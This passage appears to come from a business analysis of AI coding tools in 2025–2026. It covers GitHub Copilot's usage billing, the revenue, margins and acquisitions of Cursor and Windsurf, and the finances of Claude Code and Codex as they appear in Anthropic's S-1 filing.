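By the following quarter, credit consumption from agentic features on GitHub had more than doubled since the new billing began, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Prices hardly explain this, because billing was metered throughout that period. A shift towards more expensive models would raise consumption without more work being done, but Microsoft was steering customers towards a cheap coding model of its own, which had 3 million Copilot users in the month before the call. Customers who had seen their bills were using agents more, which is better evidence of demand than the 60% increase.

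Revenue does not rise in proportion to consumption, however, because customers pay extra only when they exceed their allowance. A Business customer who used $25 of credits per seat in July, for example, paid only the $19 subscription because the temporary allowance was $30. If use had doubled to $50 by October, when the allowance was back to $19, the bill would be $50, an increase of 163%. Some of Microsoft's revenue growth after August therefore comes from the end of the promotion, and October to December will be the first full quarter without it.

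On the October call, Microsoft again did not disclose Copilot's revenue or a new count of users or subscribers. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said that Microsoft 365's commercial cloud business, where the company now reports Copilot, had beaten expectations because of stronger GitHub Copilot adoption and usage. An analyst said the change in billing had brought in a lot of revenue. Nadella replied that usage charges would spread fastest in coding, where customers were already used to paying as they go. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that Hood expects customers of Microsoft's other products to take longer.

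Metering should also have improved Copilot's margin, since heavy users no longer cost GitHub more than they pay, but Microsoft doesn't publish the margin either. It depends partly on which models customers choose. Foley reports that Microsoft can use OpenAI's models without paying royalties until 2032, so it pays only to run them. It presumably has to pay Anthropic for Claude.

GitHub now has to keep metered prices low enough for customers to keep using more. It released Copilot Fusion on the day of the October call. Fusion combines several models on one task and, according to Nadella, can match the quality of the best models at up to 77% lower cost. If a task becomes 77% cheaper, customers must run more than four times as many tasks for GitHub to earn the same amount.

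## Cursor and Windsurf: startups built on other companies' models

Cursor and Windsurf began as startups that bought access to language models, largely from companies that would later compete with them, and resold it inside a code editor. Unlike GitHub, neither had an owner that could absorb losses or run OpenAI's models on its own machines.

### Two first ideas, dropped for coding

Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, who met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Anysphere in 2022. Their first product, before Cursor, was a tool for mechanical engineers, meant to predict the next step in a computer-aided design program much as Copilot predicts the next line of code. Truell said on Lenny's Podcast in 2025 that Copilot's preview had impressed the founders, who therefore thought the coding market was taken and looked for a less competitive field.

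Cursor's founders first tried to build an AI tool for mechanical engineers, but it went badly. None of them was a mechanical engineer, so they were guessing at what their users needed, and there was far less design data than code to train a model on. After some months they went back to coding tools because they thought the existing companies were not ambitious enough. They expected models to change all of programming, and Copilot was still mostly an autocomplete.

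Exafunction started further from programming. Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen founded it in 2021 to help companies run machine-learning work on graphics chips, the processors that most AI models need. Its software let customers share pools of chips instead of leaving them idle. Mohan said, also on Lenny's Podcast, that by mid-2022 the company managed more than 10,000 chips and had a few million dollars of revenue. But he expected the business to become a commodity, because if every customer ran the same kind of model, the transformer, they would all need the same infrastructure and buy it from the cheapest provider. Mohan and Chen, who used Copilot themselves, decided over a weekend to change direction and told their staff on Monday.

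Exafunction built Codeium, a free completion tool that ran on the company's own infrastructure. In November 2024 the company added Windsurf, a code editor with an agent, and later renamed itself Windsurf.

The founders told these stories after their new products had succeeded, so the stories probably make the decisions look clearer than they were. The dates do support one part of them, that Copilot already had paying subscribers when the two firms switched. Those subscribers were proof of a market, which Kite never had. Neither firm could know whether anyone would pay a startup when GitHub was selling something similar for less.

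Cursor launched in March 2023 as a modified version of VS Code. According to 鲍's Chinese-language history of the company, *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, Truell needed twelve months to reach $1 million in ARR.

### Cursor's revenue, figure by figure

Anysphere was a private company until August 2026 and published no financial statements, so its growth is known from a few run-rate figures that vary widely in reliability.

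| Date | Run-rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | Sacra's estimate, for the end of 2024 |
| June 2025 | over $500 million | Cursor, announcing a funding round |
| November 2025 | over $1 billion | Cursor, announcing a funding round |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | Bloomberg, citing an unnamed person |
| April 2026 | $3 billion | Press figure |
| June 2026 | $4 billion | Sacra's estimate, for May |

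Cursor announced the June and November 2025 figures itself. A company raising money has an incentive to choose a flattering month, but its investors can check the numbers. The later figures come from unnamed people and outside estimates. The first and last rows come from Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch*.

Cursor's 2026 figures are at least consistent with one another. 鲍 cites a reported revenue run-rate of $2.7 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier, which implies an earlier figure of roughly $190 million. Cursor passed that level between January and June 2025, and around March if growth was smooth. The $2.7 billion therefore probably describes March 2026, between the $2 billion of February and the $3 billion of April, though it was published later.

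Large companies clearly account for more than half of Cursor's revenue, but the reported figures are too inconsistent to support a more precise share. One report gives the enterprise share as 75%. Another gives enterprise revenue as $2.6 billion, which is only 65% if the total was $4 billion. Both can be right only if the total was about $3.5 billion, which Cursor may have passed in May. Barchart (2026), an investor news feed, instead gives $2.6 billion as Cursor's whole run-rate. Sacra's older estimate of the enterprise share is about 60%.

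PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) reports that Cursor has over a million daily users and an annual revenue run-rate of $2 billion. That is about $2,000 a year per daily user, or $167 a month, compared with $20 a month for an individual subscription. Subscribers who don't use the tool every day inflate the average, but most of the gap must come from employers and from charges for use beyond the basic plan.

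Cursor's recognised revenue for 2025 was much smaller than its year-end run-rate of about $1.4 billion. If the run-rate grew smoothly between the dates in the table, Cursor earned about $106 million from January to early June, $318 million from then to mid-November, and $154 million in the rest of the year, for a total of roughly $580 million.

### Buying from a competitor

When a Cursor user gives a task to one of Anthropic's Claude models, Cursor is entitled to report the money it collects as revenue, but it owes much of that money to Anthropic. A reseller with a $4 billion run-rate and a 10% gross margin has $400 million a year left to pay its staff and other expenses, the same amount as an ordinary software company with $500 million in sales and an 80% margin.

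The model maker can also sell directly. Suppose a customer uses tokens with a list price of $100. They cost the model maker $40 to produce, and the reseller pays $90 for them after a negotiated discount.

| | Reseller's profit | Model maker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller sells at $100 | $10 | $50 |
| Reseller cuts its price to $70 | –$20 | $50 |
| Model maker sells directly at $70 | – | $30 |

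The model maker can charge $70 and earn $30 per customer, while the reseller would lose money on every sale at that price. The model maker might still hesitate, because each customer who moves from the reseller to the direct product reduces its profit on that customer from $50 to $30. Undercutting the reseller pays only if direct customers use more, stay longer or would otherwise have gone to another model.

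Anthropic launched Claude Code in 2025. According to a press account cited by 鲍, Anthropic executives privately told Cursor's managers before the launch that Claude Code was more a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026 its annualized revenue run-rate was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

The same account quotes a Cursor employee as saying that Cursor's purchases once made up 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. That is hard to believe as a share of the total. Anthropic has put its run-rate at the start of 2025 at about $1 billion, when Cursor's was about $100 million, so Cursor would have had to spend four times its own revenue on Claude to supply even 40%. The employee may have meant a narrower category of sales. Whatever the true share, the two companies needed each other while they competed.

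In June 2025, amid press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Mohan said that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude in the editor by buying access directly from Anthropic, but Windsurf lost those sales.

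### Gross margins

Neither company has published a gross margin, so all the evidence comes from unnamed people.

TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that a person close to Windsurf's business called its gross margins "very negative". The report gave no percentage. Windsurf charged individuals $15 a month, less than Cursor, and had to offer much the same models to compete.

鲍 describes Cursor's gross margin as staying negative while its revenue soared. In April 2026 TechCrunch reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the margin had recently risen slightly above zero, with Cursor making money on large companies but still losing it on individual developers. If that is right, Cursor was earning almost nothing on a revenue run-rate of about $3 billion, even before paying its engineers.

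Flat fees would produce that pattern because individuals who pay for an agent tend to use it heavily, while large companies also pay for many employees who rarely do.

A slightly positive margin is still much better than a negative one. At a margin of minus 20%, doubling sales doubles the loss, whereas at zero, growth adds no loss and any cut in model prices becomes profit. Cursor reached a slightly positive margin by both charging customers more and paying less for models.

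### Charging more

Until June 2025, Cursor's $20 Pro plan included 500 fast requests a month and unlimited slower requests after that. That month Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of model use, priced at the model makers' rates. It also introduced a $200-a-month Ultra plan for heavy users. GitHub made much the same change to Copilot a year later.

Truell justified the change by the cost of agents. The hardest requests, he wrote, cost ten times as much as simple ones. Cursor estimated how many requests of median size the new allowance would cover, and the estimates show that the price rise depended on the model:

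| Model | Requests for $20 | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Any, under the old plan | 500 | 4.0 cents |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | about 225 | 8.9 cents |
| Google's Gemini | about 550 | 3.6 cents |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | about 650 | 3.1 cents |

Users of OpenAI's model got slightly more than before, while users of Claude, which many programmers prefer, got less than half as much. A user whose requests were ten times the median size would run out after 22 requests.

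Many users had not understood the change and received charges they did not expect. On 4 July Truell apologised. Cursor refunded unexpected charges dating back to 16 June but kept the new pricing.

The change stopped the worst losses but didn't create much profit. A subscriber who uses the whole $20 allowance brings Cursor $20 and costs it $20, minus any discount Cursor has negotiated. Cursor profits only on individuals who leave part of their allowance unused or who use models that cost Cursor less than it charges.

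Employers felt the effect later because they buy by the year. In July 2026, *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) relayed reports by The Information of steep increases at renewal. Cursor had moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and contracts signed on the old terms were now running out, so prices rose without a new price list. The drug company Sanofi and the security firm Druva faced renewals at about five times the previous year's price.

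One IT consulting firm with 800 licences paid about $200,000 for the year to May 2026. Cursor asked for about $1.5 million for the same usage, and the two sides settled on $250,000.

| | Total | Per licence per month |
|---|---|---|
| Old contract | $200,000 | $21 |
| Cursor's first offer | $1,500,000 | $156 |
| Settlement | $250,000 | $26 |

Cursor's opening offer of $1.5 million is a poor guide to its costs, but if it roughly matched the firm's usage at metered prices, the old contract had covered only 13% of that usage. Even if serving the firm cost Cursor half as much, $750,000, its margin was minus 275% on the old contract and would be minus 200% on the new one, unless the firm used Cursor less or moved to cheaper models. Cursor cut its first offer by five-sixths, which suggests that it valued keeping the customer, or the revenue figure, more than recovering its costs that year.

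Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said the company might not renew because Claude Code was a better deal. He was negotiating at the time, so the remark was partly a tactic. The consulting firm that refused to pay Cursor $1.5 million expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025. The firm had money for AI, but it evidently thought Cursor's product was worth only a modest fee on top of the models, which it valued far more.

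Constantin argues that some customers were going further and replacing both products with open-source "harnesses", the programs that surround a model and turn it into an agent. This saved them up to 97%. A free harness competes with the part of the product that a reseller builds itself. If free harnesses become good enough, Cursor will face a supplier that can undercut it on models and volunteers who offer the rest of the product for free.

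### Paying less: Cursor's own models

Cursor ran its completion feature, Tab, on its own small model, and in November 2024 it bought Supermaven, Jacob Jackson's second completion business, to improve Tab. By September 2025 Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor therefore controlled the oldest part of its product. It mainly resold other companies' large models for chat and agents, and most of its spending went to those models.

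In October 2025 Cursor released Composer, its own model for agents. 鲍 dates the serious effort to 5 January 2026, when Truell told an urgent all-staff meeting that Cursor had to build its own models. Later versions of Composer start from Kimi, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets others download and modify. Cursor then trains it further on coding work. Cursor says that more than 85% of the work in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was its own.

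Starting from Moonshot's Kimi makes sense for Cursor, which had seen Anthropic cut off Windsurf. Moonshot cannot take back a model already running on Cursor's machines, though it can stop publishing new ones. Lucas Garza, an engineer at Cursor, told reporters that developers liked Composer's speed and low price, especially as AI bills strained their teams' budgets.

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the effect on margin. Suppose customers use $100 of models at list price, for which the suppliers charge Cursor $95. Half of that use then moves to Cursor's own model, which could do the full $95 worth of work for $30.

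| | Everything resold | Half on own model, same price | Half on own model, at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $75 |
| Cost of models | $95 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| Gross profit | $5 | $37.50 | $12.50 |
| Gross margin | 5% | 37.5% | 16.7% |

The last column is the realistic one, since customers choose the cheaper model for its lower price. In that case, revenue falls by a quarter while gross profit more than doubles. A company judged on its run-rate therefore has an incentive to resell an expensive model, which makes the business look larger, even though it would earn more gross profit by selling a cheap one.

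Gross margin also excludes the cost of training a model, which companies normally count as research spending. A reseller that builds its own model trades a cost that rises with each sale for a large upfront one, which it must pay again when rivals release something better. Training also takes a great many chips. Cursor lacked its suppliers' scale, which was the main reason for its choice of buyer.

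### How three companies divided Windsurf

Windsurf ran out of time to try the same thing at scale. It released its first software engineering models, SWE-1, in May 2025, when it was already negotiating a sale. Bloomberg reported that month that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion.

The deal never closed, and OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired in July. Press reports blamed a dispute with Microsoft, whose agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology and might have covered Windsurf's too. On 11 July Google hired Mohan, Chen and a group of researchers, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion, mostly described as a fee for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Google did not buy shares or take over any customers.

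Most of the staff stayed with the product after the founders left. Three days later Cognition, the maker of a coding agent called Devin, agreed to buy the editor, the brand, the remaining employees and the business. It did not announce a price, but said that Windsurf had ARR of $82 million and more than 350 corporate customers, and that enterprise revenue was doubling every quarter. Press reports that spring, citing anonymous sources, had put ARR somewhat higher, at about $100 million.

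The split of Windsurf between Google and Cognition separated assets that are normally sold together. Google paid $2.4 billion for people and a licence and got none of the revenue, while Cognition got all of the revenue for an undisclosed sum. If Windsurf's value had come from its sales, the larger payment would have gone with the customers. Windsurf's gross margin was very negative, so those customers cost more to serve than they paid, and whoever took them on needed a plan to fix that.

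Cognition also got Claude back for Windsurf's users, promising them full access to Anthropic's newest models about five weeks after Anthropic had cut them off. Windsurf had the same technology as before but a different likely owner.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

In April 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to supply computing power for training Cursor's models and obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion. If it didn't buy Cursor, it would pay $10 billion. Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes this sum as payment for working together, while ABI Research's *SpaceX Signs US$60 Billion Merger Agreement with Cursor* (2026) calls it a break-up fee. Either way, Cursor would get $10 billion or a sale, and no longer needed to persuade investors to fund its models.

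SpaceX had until 30 days after its stock-market listing to decide whether to buy Cursor. It listed on 12 June and announced the purchase on 16 June (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). The merger took effect on 14 August (Nordqvist, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, 2026).

How high the price was depends on which revenue one divides it by:

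| Measure of revenue | Amount | $60 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate, February 2026 | $2 billion | 30 |
| Run-rate, about June 2026 | $4 billion | 15 |
| Recognised revenue, 2025 (estimate above) | $580 million | about 103 |

SpaceX fixed its $60 billion price for Cursor in April, and by June Cursor's run-rate had grown enough to roughly halve the price as a multiple of run-rate. OpenAI's $3 billion offer for Windsurf was about 37 times the annual recurring revenue that Cognition later announced for Windsurf.

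SpaceX also paid entirely in its own shares. They traded at about $201 on the day of the announcement, according to Barchart, so $60 billion came to some 300 million shares. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists about 13.6 billion shares outstanding in October, so Cursor's owners received roughly 2% of the company. PitchBook calculates that SpaceX's listing valued it at 125 times its 2025 revenue. Relative to revenue, SpaceX's shares were very expensive and Cursor was slightly less so. A buyer paying cash might well have offered much less, so the $60 billion is a weak measure of what Cursor's business was worth.

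PitchBook's analysts estimate that xAI was losing 44 cents before interest, tax and depreciation for every dollar of revenue, and they ask whether SpaceX would do better to spend its capital on rockets and satellites.

One case for the purchase had little to do with Cursor's profits. Musk had no popular coding product, and Cursor had over a million daily users, whose work shows where models succeed and fail. According to 鲍, Musk posted that recent versions of Grok, xAI's model, had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor data. Cursor needed chips. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run, and pass the saving on to customers. It pointed to Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as a first result.

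The purchase makes Cursor less dependent on its suppliers, but it will still need Anthropic for programmers who want Claude. Anthropic could treat a Cursor owned by Musk as it treated Windsurf when that company was about to join OpenAI, but it now has a reason to be careful. Fortune (2026) found in SpaceX's listing prospectus that Anthropic, Cursor's largest rival, will pay SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for computing capacity. That is $15 billion a year, nearly four times Cursor's run-rate.

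### Cursor in SpaceX's accounts

Although SpaceX is publicly listed, its results so far disclose little about Cursor, which it includes in a segment called Super Intelligence along with Grok, the social network X and the computing capacity that SpaceX rents out. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, and lists the Cursor purchase among the reasons.

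Cursor can account for only a small part of that increase. SpaceX owned it for 48 days of the quarter, and at a run-rate of $4 billion it would have earned about $526 million in that time, a tenth of the increase. Anthropic's payments come to $3.75 billion in a full quarter. For a whole year, Sacra gives about $4 billion from Cursor and roughly $26 billion from contracted computing.

A quarterly report would not settle the question of margin either, because its figures are unaudited. US rules generally require a buyer to file the audited accounts of a company it has bought only if that company is large relative to the buyer, and the usual threshold is 20%. Cursor cost about 3% of SpaceX's market value, and its 2025 revenue was about 3% of SpaceX's, so SpaceX probably did not have to file Cursor's accounts. The last revenue figure Cursor published before the sale is therefore still the one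 it announced in November 2025, and it has never published its margin.

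## Claude Code and Codex: model makers sell coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI sold models to companies that made coding tools before they had coding agents of their own. Sacra's *Anthropic* dates the launch of Claude Code to February 2025, Codex's command-line version to April and its cloud version to May. A year later Claude Code was earning more than Cursor, one of Anthropic's largest customers.

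### What a model maker can do that a reseller can't

A company that trains its own model pays no supplier's mark-up, so it can include more use in a flat fee. Suppose, as in the Cursor example, that tokens with a list price of $100 cost the model maker $40 to produce and a reseller $90 to buy. Both sell a plan for $200 a month.

| | Reseller | Model maker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of $100 of tokens | $90 | $40 |
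| Use at which the plan breaks even, at list price | $222 | $500 |
| Tasks that this covers at $1.01 each | 220 | 495 |

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a request costs $1.01 on average. At its break-even point, the model maker sells tokens for 40% of the metered price. A reseller that matched the offer would lose $250 a month on the same customer.

When chips are scarce, a flat fee still costs a model maker more than the table implies, because a subscriber's tokens use capacity that a metered customer might have paid for in full. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at higher prices than usual, according to Sacra. A few people also use far more tokens than the rest. In *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, CostHawk, which tracks AI spending, counted 53 billion tokens for its heaviest user in one month.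 Even if all of them were cached input at $0.40 per million, a tenth of the normal price for Claude Opus 5.5, they would cost $21,200.

Anthropic therefore charges individuals and large employers differently. Sacra lists a Pro plan at $20 a month and Max plans at $100 and $200, each with a usage allowance that covers Claude Code. The self-service Enterprise plan costs $20 per seat, with a minimum of 20 seats, plus metered rates for all usage. Willison writes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that in April 2026 both companies released new models at higher prices and moved enterprise customers, who tend to sign for a year, from very large discounts to list prices. He suspects they did this because they had finally found, in coding agents, a product people would pay for.

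Cheap plans for individuals can lead to sales to employers. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out that Anthropic records the computing used by free users as a sales and marketing expense. In its reading, Anthropic wants developers to use the product on their own and then press their employers to buy it. Kite also had free users, but it offered employers a product for only about four months.

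A model maker also learns from its coding tool. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* describes a large base of developers who give Anthropic constant feedback, along with its own staff, who use the tool every day. Nobody outside the company can measure how much this improves the next model, though SpaceX wanted Cursor partly for the same kind of data. Anthropic also wants a good coding agent to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

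### Claude Code's first year

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and launched it fully in May (Anthropic, 2025). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion of annualised revenue within six months. Cursor announced that it had passed the same mark in November 2025, but it had been on sale since March 2023.

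In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code's run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion and that businesses accounted for more than half of it. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reports that the run-rate had more than doubled since the start of the year. It must therefore have been about $1.25 billion at the start of January, not far above its November level, and doubled in about six weeks.

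Weekly users also doubled in those six weeks, so revenue per user hardly changed and nearly all the growth came from new users. Most of Copilot's jump in mid-2026 came instead from charging existing customers in a new way.

Better models are the most likely explanation for the surge. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, argues that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025, were modest improvements but enough to make coding agents, which had often made mistakes, reliable enough for daily use. The timing fits, allowing a month or two for people to notice. The explanation also fits the case of Kite, where the same kind of buyer declined to pay for a tool that wasn't good enough.

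### Later estimates disagree

Every later revenue figure for Claude Code is an outside estimate. The table compares these estimates with Anthropic's total run-rate, using Futurum Group's figures up to May and Sacra's estimates from July onward.

| 2026 | Claude Code | All of Anthropic | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February (company figure) | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | 18% |
| April | over $10 billion | $30 billion | over 33% |
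| May | about $8 billion | $47 billion | 17% |
| June | $14 billion | between $47 billion and $65 billion | 22–30% |
| Late 2026 | $16–19 billion | $80 billion | 20–24% |

The April and May estimates can both be right only if Claude Code's revenue fell by a fifth while Anthropic's total revenue grew by more than half.

Claude Code's revenue is hard to estimate partly because the product has no price of its own. A developer who pays $100 a month for Max may use it for coding all day, or may mostly chat with Claude and open Claude Code twice a week. An estimator has to decide how much of the $100 to count as coding revenue, and has to make the same decision for a company that pays metered rates for everything its staff do with Claude. Counting the whole subscription whenever the subscriber has used Claude Code gives a much higher number than dividing the fee according to token use.

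If Claude Code made up around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, that would fit the February, May and late-2026 figures but not the April estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, a fifth of Anthropic's revenue was about $3.4 billion. Anthropic's total revenue from programming would be higher, because Cursor and other coding tools also buy Claude, and those purchases don't count as Claude Code revenue.

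### What the S-1 reveals about coding

The best evidence on Anthropic's finances is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with US regulators on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic added third-quarter results a week later. Neither version breaks revenue down by product, so the S-1 can't settle the disagreement over Claude Code.

Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay. Sacra and 华尔街见闻 give the amounts:

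| | Usage-based | Subscriptions | Subscriptions' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% |
| January to June 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| January to September 2026 | $26.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 21% |

Claude Code revenue appears in both columns, since individuals use it on Pro and Max while many employers pay by the token. The subscription column also includes company seats. Even if individuals accounted for only a quarter of that column, they would have paid Anthropic about $800 million in the first half of 2026, though not all of them were programmers. Adam Smith's conclusion that individual developers don't pay for tools would be hard to defend in 2026.

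Anthropic's writing about coding is mostly descriptive. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's account of Claude Code, which mentions code completion only as a starting point and then turns to planning, testing and debugging. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic sorts AI products into three generations: chatbots, copilots that sit inside one application, and "virtual collaborators" that take a goal and work on it for a long time. By that scheme, Copilot as GitHub first sold it belongs to an earlier generation. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the market that way because it sells the newest kind of product.

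More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. According to Sacra, they provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

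### Whether Anthropic makes money

Anthropic recognised $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The quarterly results, from *Anthropic’s IPO* (Sacra and Lorica, 2026), are less even than that growth suggests. The January-to-March figures for profit and computing were calculated from the others by subtraction.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss | Revenue per dollar of computing |
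|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | – | –$1.7 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | 47% | –$0.6 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half came mainly from accounting adjustments to financial instruments whose value rose along with the company's own, so it reveals little about the business. The operating result is a better guide, but it can also mislead. The third-quarter operating loss was calculated after deducting about $2 billion of charges for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion.

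The computing figure includes the cost of training new models, so Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving customers, must be higher than the table suggests. The filing doesn't show whether a Claude Code subscriber is more or less profitable than a company that buys tokens for a customer-service bot. Still, Anthropic covered its training, staff and marketing costs for one quarter, whereas Cursor was reported to be barely covering the cost of models.

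Anthropic's costs are also much more fixed than its revenue. Sacra counts about $895 billion of commitments to buy or lease computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. Customers had contracted to pay Anthropic $13.8 billion, about a fifth of the amount due that year. As Fried points out, many customers pay by use and haven't committed to several years. Some of the money goes to SpaceX, Cursor's new owner. Those payments could now reach $3.1 billion a month, up from the $1.25 billion in SpaceX's prospectus, though either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

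### The "20 times" claim

In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, according to 华尔街见闻's article on the S-1. The top 5% of Claude Enterprise users on Claude Code spent about 20 times that. Accounts of the S-1, including the summary at the top of the same article, often apply the multiple to Claude Code users in general.

So the claim compares the heaviest coders with the average for everyone else. Twenty times $75 is $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, for a person whose seat costs $240. At the average cost per request that Zhu and colleagues found, $1,500 pays for nearly 1,500 tasks a month, or about 70 per working day, which someone running several agents at once could manage.

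What the typical Claude Code user spends is a different matter. Take 100 Claude Code users, of whom the top five spend $1,500 each, and try three invented levels for the other 95:

| The other 95 spend, per month | Average for all 100 | Multiple of $75 |
|---|---|---|
| $75 | $146 | 1.9 |
| $200 | $265 | 3.5 |
| $400 | $455 | 6.1 |

The average would reach 20 times only if the other 95 spent as much as the top five. The true multiple is probably below 10, which is still a large difference between programmers and other office workers.

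It also helps explain why investors worry about what comes after coding. Anthropic is pushing Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, and says people are adopting it faster than they did Claude Code at the same stage. But if Cowork users keep spending about $75 a month, Anthropic needs 20 of them to match the revenue from one heavy coder.

### Retention of about 900%

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying nine times as much. Before the filing, PitchBook had estimated 140–170%, which would already be excellent for a software company.

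Much of Anthropic's growth must therefore have come from existing customers. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17.0 billion a year later. Nine times the first figure is nearly three-quarters of the second, so customers who were already buying in 2025 could account for that share. The real share is lower, because Anthropic leaves Pro and Max subscribers out of the calculation, on the ground that it can't tell from a fixed price whether a customer is expanding or shrinking.

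The figure is a poor measure of programmers' satisfaction. Lorica explains that it reflects customers who began with very small purchases. A company that spent $5,000 on a trial in 2025 and $45,000 in 2026 has a retention of 900%, and so does one whose spending rose ninefold because it moved its engineers from chat to agents. Resellers presumably count as well. When Cursor's sales multiply, so do its purchases of Claude, and Anthropic would record the increase as higher spending by an existing customer.

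Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or commercial terms. Fried cites outside experts who think many of these customers were querying Claude on a huge scale to train their own models.

A customer who can increase spending ninefold in a year without signing a new contract can cut it just as easily. Retention of 900% won't last in any case, because a customer who already spends $10 million a year can't keep multiplying that amount.

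### Price cuts and slower growth

Anthropic says in its S-1 that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer must therefore run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) stresses that about 80% of revenue came from customers who pay by use. A fall in token prices therefore affects most of the business immediately. Under a flat subscription, Anthropic would keep the saving.

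So far, price cuts have had a small effect on Anthropic's revenue growth. Anthropic estimated that they lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Growth had been 144% a quarter earlier, so price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. However, Opus 5.5 came out too late to affect third-quarter revenue much, and Willison describes a new price war that began the same month, when OpenAI released two new models. Price cuts could therefore have a larger effect in the fourth quarter.

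Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mostly on the models. He says users disliked several versions of Opus released in 2026, Anthropic's Fable model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that use drops in the summer, and expects growth to pick up again. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the slowdown alongside Anthropic's return to an operating loss. Computing costs rose by $4.3 billion between the two quarters, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

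If Mowshowitz is right, coding customers switch when a rival's model is better, which is good for buyers but bad for sellers. One figure in the S-1 supports him. Models that Anthropic had released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. A company whose customers move to newer models within six months has to keep developing replacements, which is very expensive.

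Anthropic expects its growth to slow. Kedrosky expects this to happen "as the coding era ends", but there is little evidence that it is ending, as revenue was still rising by nearly half in a quarter. Lorica's caution that coding may be a special case is more persuasive. Programmers took to AI unusually fast, and companies may build more software when it gets cheaper, whereas processing insurance claims faster doesn't create more claims. If Lorica is right, price cuts do less harm in coding than in the rest of Anthropic's business, and the company's difficulty will be finding another kind of work like it.

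### Codex inside ChatGPT

OpenAI sells Codex mainly by including it in paid ChatGPT subscriptions, so it started with a huge audience and did not have to persuade programmers to open new accounts. Willison notes that in February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom 50 million, or 5.6%, paid for a consumer subscription. Codex gives OpenAI a way to earn more from existing subscribers and gives other users a reason to subscribe.

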